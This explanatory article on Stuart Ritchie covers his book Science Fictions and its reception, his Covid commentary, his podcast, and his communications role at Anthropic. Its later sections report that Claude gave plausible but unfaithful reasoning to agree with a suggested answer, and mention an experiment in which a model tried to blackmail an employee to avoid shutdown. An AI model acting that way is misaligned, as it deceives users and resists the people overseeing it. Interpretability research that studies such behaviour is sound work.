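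The effect was small, partly because many of the control releases were already careful. Headlines matched the evidence in 56 per cent of news stories when the team had tried to correct the release's claims, and in 52 per cent when it had not. The main claims in the stories did not differ significantly. When Adams and colleagues sorted the releases by what they actually contained, the gap in headlines grew to 60 against 32 per cent, but that comparison was not randomised, so it again shows only a correlation. The trial did not test what happens when somebody adds hype. It gives some support to Ritchie's view that press releases influence headlines, but much less than he suggests, which is an awkward error in a chapter on overstating research.

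The original result has partly held up. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study with 348 releases from 2014 and 2015. The link between exaggeration in releases and in the news was similar for causal claims and still strong for animal research, but it disappeared for advice. They suspect their definition of exaggeration was the problem, because it would have included a press officer's sensible warning not to eat too much chocolate. They again found no significant gain in news coverage for exaggerated releases, though they cite a Dutch study in which such releases were 1.5 times more likely to make the news.

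Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) found in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* that overstated causal claims in press releases became less common after the 2014 study. When an interviewer for the European Science-Media Hub's *A scientist's opinion* (2022) asked Petroc Sumner whether his team's work had caused the improvement, he replied that it was correlated.

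### Incentives and remedies

Ritchie argues that all four failings arise because scientists' careers depend on how many papers they publish and in which journals. Results that are "positive, flashy, novel, newsworthy" bring the greatest rewards, so a researcher gains less from spending a year checking someone else's finding than from announcing a new one. Some researchers split a modest project into several papers, a practice known as salami slicing. Others cite their own work to raise their h-index, a score based on how many papers a researcher has published and how often they are cited. Some institutions pay cash for publications.

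Many of his remedies are meant to expose flawed research and get unexciting results published. He argues that universities should not investigate their own staff for fraud, and that journals should publish null results and replications, with some journals perhaps publishing nothing else. Researchers should preregister their studies, rely less on the conventional threshold for statistical significance, and share their data so that others can find mistakes, as happened with the austerity spreadsheet. Ritchie also favours software that detects errors and plagiarism, larger collaborations, and preprints (papers that scientists post online before peer review). But he expects some people to get round any technical rule, and writes that the solutions "will have to be motivational and cultural".

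### Reviews

*Science Fictions* made the shortlist for the Royal Society's 2021 prize, which went to Merlin Sheldrake's *Entangled Life*. Quillette's *'Science Fictions' Review* (2020) praises Ritchie's book as "engaging, story-led, and well-organised".

Sanders recommended the book to new graduate students and particularly liked the chapter on bias, but thought the book contained few new ideas. He suggested adding "IN PSYCHOLOGY" to many of Ritchie's broad statements about science, borrowing a joke from the book about a Twitter account that adds "IN MICE" to headlines about animal research. The criticism is partly fair, since psychology is the field Ritchie knows best. But the book also covers fraud in other fields. Macchiarini was a surgeon, and Publishers Weekly's review highlights the physicist Jan Hendrik Schön, who falsified data about a new kind of transistor.

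Sanders's best point is that the bias Ritchie describes may also affect the book's own evidence. A paper that finds serious problems in the scientific literature is easier to publish than one that reaches no clear conclusion, so Ritchie may be overestimating how common fraud and bias are. Sanders also doubts two of the remedies, large collaborations and preprints. A large collaboration may have no member with the expertise to check all the results, so nobody takes responsibility for them. Preprints let some awful Covid-19 research into public debate.

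Econlib's *Brains and Bias 2*, the second and more critical half of that review, objects to Ritchie's suspicion of academics who publish a lot. The reviewer argues that computers make research cheaper, so more papers need not mean worse ones. He also complains that Ritchie worries about drug companies but says almost nothing about the government, which pays for nearly half of American research.

In a review essay on *Science Fictions* for the journal *Prometheus*, Scally finds Ritchie's remedies sensible but too shallow. Ritchie suggests that a deeper cause than career incentives is people's natural tendency to compete for status. Scally replies that scientists compete because there are too few jobs and grants, and that the real problem is who controls the money. Both explanations could be true, and Ritchie's remedies would be useful either way, but he says less about how to change the incentives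 than about how to catch mistakes.

### Does the book feed distrust of science?

*Science Fictions* describes "a deep corruption within science itself", a phrase James McConnachie (2020) quoted in a Sunday Times review. Ritchie was aware that such a book could be useful to people who reject science altogether. In 2019 the US Department of Agriculture told its researchers to label their published work "preliminary". Ritchie argues that nobody believed the motive for this apparently modest reform was innocent, because much of the department's research concerned climate change and the results were inconvenient for the Trump administration.

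His main answer, on the last page, is that "the ideals of the scientific process aren't the problem"; the problem is that researchers betray them in practice. Scally adds that good science, not science deniers, exposed the failures the book describes. This is a good reply to anyone who reads the book carefully, but not everyone will. The Aquila Report's *Why so much science is wrong, false, puffed, or misleading* recommends the book to readers in a year when "scientists seemed to have gotten everything wrong", although the reviewer, a self-described contrarian, recognises that Ritchie wants to fix science.

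Ritchie told Times Higher Education that the many rushed and overhyped studies of Covid-19 treatments had strongly vindicated his arguments, but that vaccine development had been far less prone to such problems. He also helped found the website covidfaq.co, which The Psychologist (2021) mentions in an article about psychologists tackling misinformation.

### Psychologists and the coronavirus

Ritchie wrote about Covid-19 before the book came out. In *Don't trust the psychologists on coronavirus* (Ritchie, 2020), a 31 March article for the British website UnHerd, he accused psychologists of "disgracing themselves" by telling the public not to worry so much.

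He gave several examples. In early February, David DeSteno wrote in the New York Times that fear was making people overestimate their chance of catching the virus. On 28 February, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a co-author of *Nudge*, blamed "probability neglect", in which people fix on a frightening outcome and ignore how unlikely it is. On 12 March, after 827 people had died in Italy, Gerd Gigerenzer compared the pandemic to terrorism and swine flu, which he thought had caused more fear than their death tolls justified.

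Ritchie looked up the research behind Sunstein's claim, a 2001 paper. In the experiment Sunstein relied on, 156 students said how much they would pay to avoid an imaginary electric shock. Ritchie did not dispute the experiment, but thought it had very little to do with a new virus. He also pointed out that psychologists could have chosen a bias with the opposite effect, such as the tendency to underestimate exponential growth, which would make people too calm about an epidemic. If the theory can explain both panic and complacency, it cannot be used to judge how dangerous the virus is. By 26 March Sunstein was arguing for aggressive social distancing, without mentioning his earlier column.

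The article annoyed some people, and a week later Jon Sutton, the editor of the British Psychological Society's magazine, put their objections to Ritchie in *'We need a certain amount of humility'* (Sutton, 2020). Sutton pointed out that psychologists had done research on earlier epidemics and were advising the government. Ritchie replied that he could not tell whether the official advice rested on particular studies or just on thoughtful people's common sense. Sutton also suggested that the early articles looked worse in hindsight. Ritchie answered that even the first of them had appeared well after China imposed the largest quarantine in history.

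Ritchie was disappointed that critics had focused on the headline, since he had not meant all psychologists. They had some excuse, because his last line tells readers to "beware psychologists bearing advice". His case against the columnists is strong, but a handful of articles cannot show that a whole discipline had nothing useful to offer.

For the magazine's print edition, he proposed a more constructive test, the "Evidence Readiness Levels" that he and his colleagues had suggested. Modelled on a NASA scale, the levels would rate research by how rigorously scientists had tested it, how well it replicated, and whether anyone had used it in similar circumstances. He and his colleagues judged that much of the psychology then on offer for the pandemic would score low. When asked which areas were ready for use, he named occupational psychology, particularly the use of aptitude and personality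 tests to predict job performance. This was a bold choice, given the dispute over how well IQ tests predict performance.

### The newsletter and the podcast

Ritchie continued the book's work in his newsletter, writing about scientific controversies, bias and fraud. One of his first pieces after the newsletter moved to *i* in 2023 discussed why science seems to be getting worse. It later returned to Substack as a monthly list of links about bad science, which he called "your monthly injection of cynicism" in one issue. The latest issue of *Science Fictions* listed in Reletter, a newsletter directory, is from November 2024, so he seems to have stopped or at least paused it.

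The Studies Show, the podcast that Ritchie and Chivers began in 2023, has lasted longer. In each episode they discuss the research behind a disputed question. On 16 September 2025 they renamed it after Ritchie's book, in a post titled "Welcome to Science Fictions!". Their topics extend well beyond psychology. In August and September 2025 they covered retractions, dark matter, the decline of insects, and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake research papers (Chivers and Ritchie, 2025, *The Science Fictions Podcast*).

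They reached their hundredth episode in 2026 and called it "Replication, replication, replication", the title Ritchie and his co-authors had used for their 2012 article about the Bem affair. Four papers in *Nature* on the reliability of research prompted the episode. After that the schedule slipped. Reletter's *The Science Fictions Podcast* lists the show as active, but its recent entries include old paid episodes released free to fill gaps and apologies for missed episodes. One reads, "Stuart's been busy and Tom's been… also busy". They then gave paying subscribers a free month and promised to resume normal service that week.

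## Work at Anthropic and public statements on AI

Ritchie had discussed the dangers of AI in public before he worked for an AI company. In *The AI apocalypse debate*, a 71-minute episode of The Studies Show released on 19 September 2023, he and Chivers talked about whether AI could drive humanity to extinction. Chivers had already written a book on the subject, so he answered questions from Ritchie, who "plays the role" of a sceptic, according to the episode's description. Ritchie's questions are therefore poor evidence of what he believed.

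The reading list covered both sides. It included a survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace, an essay by the journalist Timothy B. Lee on why he was not worried, and an editorial in *Nature* arguing that talk of an AI doomsday was a distraction.

Some listeners liked the episode, and one who had thought the fear of AI was "overblown sci-fi stuff" wrote that it made the concerns tangible. Others complained on The Studies Show's website that the hosts had been less demanding than usual. One called them "extremely credulous" about forecasts from people with an interest in overstating the progress of AI, and thought they had made no real attempt to discuss the same industry's prediction that truck drivers would be obsolete by about 2019. The complaint applies particularly to Ritchie, since it was the sceptic's job to raise such points. The failure of that prediction is a reason to check the industry's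 later forecasts, but it doesn't prove them wrong.

Another listener compared the case for worrying to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an eternal reward justifies believing in God. By similar reasoning, the imagined harm is so great that people should act without evidence that it will happen. The listener doubted that Ritchie and Chivers would accept this argument for an unproven medical treatment.

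The comparison is only partly fair, because the estimated risks are not tiny. A third listener cited a forecasting tournament in which the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3.9 per cent. The median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record of predicting events, put it at 0.38 per cent. But these numbers are weaker evidence than the podcast usually discusses, because they are judgements, they differ tenfold, and the two groups barely converged after reading each other's reasons.

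In the longest comment, a listener argued that if very capable AI would be catastrophic, less capable AI should already be doing some damage, and said they knew of almost none. This test is sensible, but someone has to repeat it with each generation of models, and a result from 2023 is long out of date.

### The job

On 9 January 2024, sixteen weeks after the episode, Ritchie announced on X that he was working at Anthropic. He described the work as "research focused comms". *Smash the vase* (2025), a transcript from the Discourse and Rhetoric Group (DARG) at Loughborough University, quotes this phrase and gives his role in June 2024 as Research Communications. He was still on the Research Communications team when he hosted a discussion of interpretability in August 2025.

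Ritchie shared a post on the social network Bluesky about a vacancy for an economics writer on his team. This suggests that he had some responsibility for the team and that its work went beyond explaining technical papers.

It is unclear whether Ritchie's team belongs to Anthropic's Editorial team. Their work at least overlaps, because the job advertisement *Managing Editor* lists "research communications" among the Editorial team's publications, along with interactive formats and narrative writing about AI's effects on society. Another advertisement, for a science communicator, adds printed publications and public events. A third, *Member of Editorial Staff*, refers to an "Editorial Publishing team" that is creating a place for writing about the company and its mission.

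### A conversation about Claude's character

On 8 June 2024 Anthropic released a 37-minute conversation between Ritchie and Amanda Askell, a philosopher who works on how the company's Claude models behave. It accompanied *Claude’s Character* (2024), a company post about giving a model traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. Askell's field is alignment, the attempt to make AI models act according to human values and keep doing so as they become more capable.

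The post describes how "character training" works. Researchers write a list of traits, such as a willingness to disagree with views that seem unethical or mistaken. Claude then generates messages a user might send that are relevant to a given trait. It produces several answers to each message and ranks them by how well they fit the trait. Anthropic uses the rankings to train a preference model, a second system that scores answers, and uses those scores to adjust Claude. Claude produces all the data, but researchers check how each trait changes its behaviour.

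People disagree about values, so the company also had to decide what Claude should do with its opinions. It preferred to train Claude to be open about its leanings and curious about other people's. It rejected three simple solutions: adopting each user's views, which is pandering; always taking the middle position, which is still a single political outlook; and claiming to have no opinions, which makes a model look more objective than it is, because models pick up biases in training.

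Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer adds to every conversation, included an instruction to help with tasks even if it "personally disagrees" with the views involved. According to *What should an AI's personality be?*, Deciphr AI's summary of the conversation, Askell explained that the company uses whatever wording most effectively changes the model's behaviour, and that this wording was "kind of personifying it". She also worried that people attribute too many human qualities to AI. The two positions are compatible, but using such language, even for practical reasons, does make that misunderstanding more likely.

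They also discussed whether Claude might be conscious. Askell did not want to train it to deny this outright, because the question is unresolved and she thought people should avoid lying to models if they can. Ritchie drew out her views and explained them to listeners new to the subject.

Not everyone liked how he conducted the conversation. DARG calls his manner "rather forceful" and says that he often interrupted. One YouTube viewer asked to hear Askell "finish a thought, if you don't mind", and four others agreed. Near the end of the transcript, Askell was warning against excessive empathy for objects and imagined someone demanding prison for a person who smashes a vase. Ritchie interrupted her because she, a fellow Scot, had pronounced "vase" the American way. She explained that she had lived in America for about thirteen years, and they took a while to return to moral philosophy. The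 software developer Simon Willison (2024), in *Claude's Character*, still thought the recording was worth listening to.

### Looking inside a language model

Ritchie's second conversation, in August 2025, was with three Anthropic researchers, Joshua Batson, Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey. He began by asking whether people who use a large language model, the kind of AI behind Claude, are talking to a glorified autocomplete, a sort of search engine, or something that really thinks, perhaps even as a person does. "It turns out, rather concerningly, that nobody really knows the answer," he said, according to EC's *Nobody Knows How AI Thinks, Until You Interrupt It Mid‐Thought*, an engineering newsletter.

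The researchers work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model when it produces an answer. They have to investigate this because nobody writes a language model's rules by hand. Developers give the model huge amounts of text and have it predict the next word, and an automatic process adjusts its internal parts until the predictions improve. digifella's *Anthropic Discussion about how LLM think* (2026) recounts that Lindsey compared this process to evolution. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, but they have many other goals, and a model trained to predict words may likewise develop intermediate goals of its own.

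To turn the words it receives into the words it produces, the model computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers look for patterns in them that correspond to particular concepts. They had found one for flattery, one for mistakes in computer code, and one for the Golden Gate Bridge that appears whether the model processes a picture of the bridge or a description of driving across it. Some concepts, such as "big", have much the same pattern in several languages.

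Another pattern appears when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. It appears for 6 + 9 and 36 + 59, and also when the model works out a date in an academic citation, where nobody has asked for a sum. This suggests that the model learned a general way to add such numbers and did not just memorise the answers.

Such a pattern is only a correlation on its own. Better evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers change the activations and observe the output. When Claude is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it first activates the concept "Texas" and then answers "Austin". When the researchers replaced "Texas" with "California", the answer became "Sacramento". VideoToBlog's *Interpretability*, the fullest written account of the conversation, adds that they also substituted the Byzantine Empire and got "Constantinople". These results are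 hard to explain if the model had only memorised a sentence about Dallas.

The team also used this method to study how Claude writes rhyming couplets. Although Claude produces one word at a time, it often plans the final word of the second line before starting that line. When the researchers replaced the planned word with another, Claude wrote a different line that led sensibly to the new rhyme.

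The researchers also gave Claude a math problem too hard for it, suggested that the answer was 4 and asked it to check. Claude produced a plausible series of steps and agreed, but its activations showed that it had worked backwards, choosing steps that would end at 4. Lindsey called this "bullshitting you with an ulterior motive". "Motive" is an interpretation, since the experiment shows only how the model reached its answer. The result does mean that a model's written reasoning may not describe the process it used.

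The researchers gave a related explanation for hallucinations, the false statements that models make with confidence. One part of the model produces an answer, and another estimates whether the model can answer correctly. If that estimate is wrong, or the two parts do not communicate well, the model makes something up. Developers could make the model refuse more often when it is unsure, but it might then also refuse questions it could have answered.

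This matters for safety because people are handing more work to AI and may not check it closely. Strad, a viewer who wrote up the conversation, mentions an experiment by another team at Anthropic in which a model learned that a fictional company planned to shut it down and tried to blackmail an employee. If researchers could see such a plan forming, they might be able to stop it.

They could not yet do so reliably. The team said its "microscope" worked about 20 per cent of the time and needed skilled users. The methods explained only a minority of what went on inside a model, and the researchers had mostly applied them to smaller models than Anthropic's most capable ones. Lindsey compared the field to biology before the discovery of cells or DNA. He thought researchers were about a fifth of the way to the right language for describing what models do.

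Anthropic has since tried to make the results easier to read. Its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method that turns a model's activations into ordinary sentences. These sentences usually get the general theme of the model's input text right, but they can contain false claims about it.

### A critic of hype in a publicity job

In *Science Fictions*, Ritchie blamed scientists as well as press offices for overstated claims about research. He now helps Anthropic publicise its own research. His Bluesky profile reads "Comms at Anthropic; writer and podcaster on bad science."

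This is a conflict of interest even if everyone involved is honest. Anthropic decides which studies to promote, and it employs both the researchers and the person interviewing them. A university press office has similar incentives, but Anthropic also sells the product the research is about. Ritchie argued on Bluesky that science is political, that this is bad, and that people should make it less so. The same reasoning applies to commercial influence.

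Anthropic's advertisement for a science communicator says applicants need to know the limitations of AI in science as well as its promise, and to explain complex ideas "without sacrificing accuracy". They must also produce work that "demonstrates AI's potential and progress" and have ideas about how Anthropic can differentiate itself from other AI developers. Ritchie has spent years studying exaggerated press releases, so he is well placed to explain AI accurately. It is harder for outsiders to judge whether he can resist promoting AI and the company when that conflicts with accuracy, because they never see the drafts.

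They can judge what the company publishes, and the August 2025 conversation contains fairly little hype by Ritchie's own definition. He opened with what isn't known rather than with a breakthrough, and the researchers gave a low success rate for their own tools. But that rate weakens the examples. If the tools work one time in five, viewers are mostly seeing the cases where they worked, and the model may operate quite differently in the rest. This is much like publication bias, except that the team disclosed the failures.

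Not every write-up repeated the caveat. EC and VideoToBlog report the 20 per cent figure, but digifella and Strad leave it out. EC also presents a frequent result as a rule, saying that Claude "picks the rhyme word first", whereas VideoToBlog says that the model has chosen its rhyme early "in many cases". Four write-ups are too few to measure anything, but they suggest that even when a press office is careful, people who retell the findings can leave out the caution.

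*Claude's Character*, the post released with the Askell conversation, makes a weaker case. Anthropic reports that many people found Claude 3 more engaging and believes this "might be partially attributable" to character training, but the post does not compare models with and without the training. Anthropic adds that the effect, if real, would fit its view that successful alignment work makes models more valuable. The post gives no data to support this conclusion, which is convenient for a company that sells models and promotes itself on safety.

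Simplification is a different risk. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's March 2025 post on its interpretability research, says that models "are trained to output one word at a time". A reader on the forum Hacker News called this kind of description "poisonous" and objected that no model now available to the public is trained on next-word prediction. That objection goes too far, because developers still begin with next-word prediction, then train the model further on which whole answers people or other models prefer. The post's phrase describes the first stage well but omits the second. This omission is reasonable in an explanation for beginners but could mislead anyone trying to understand why a chatbot behaves as it does. It is unknown whether Ritchie helped write the post.

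In IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, IBM scientist Kaoutar El Maghraoui called Anthropic's work "fascinating". She knows the field, since IBM does interpretability research on its own models, but her comment is not a replication of the findings. Ameisen has also answered outside interviewers' questions in Latent Space's *The Utility of Interpretability*, on topics including open problems in the field and the risks of publishing such research.

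The harshest criticism comes from the computer scientist Cal Newport, in AI Reality Check's *Does Claude Have Private Thoughts?* He was responding to a later Anthropic report that described activity inside the model that lets it "think about a concept without writing it down". Newport said that essentially every deep neural network works this way. Without naming Ritchie, he called the way "PR people" talk about the technology "disingenuous" and thought they wanted to make the public uneasy.

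Newport is right that hidden activations are ordinary, and a phrase such as "private thoughts" makes them sound stranger than they are. But knowing that a network has hidden activations is very different from knowing which ones represent Texas and being able to change the answer by replacing them. Anthropic does publicise results that make Claude look bad, such as the faked mathematics, but this doesn't fully answer Newport's suspicion about its motives. Such results can still be good publicity for a company that wants people to think AI is powerful and that its own researchers are the ones taking the danger seriously.
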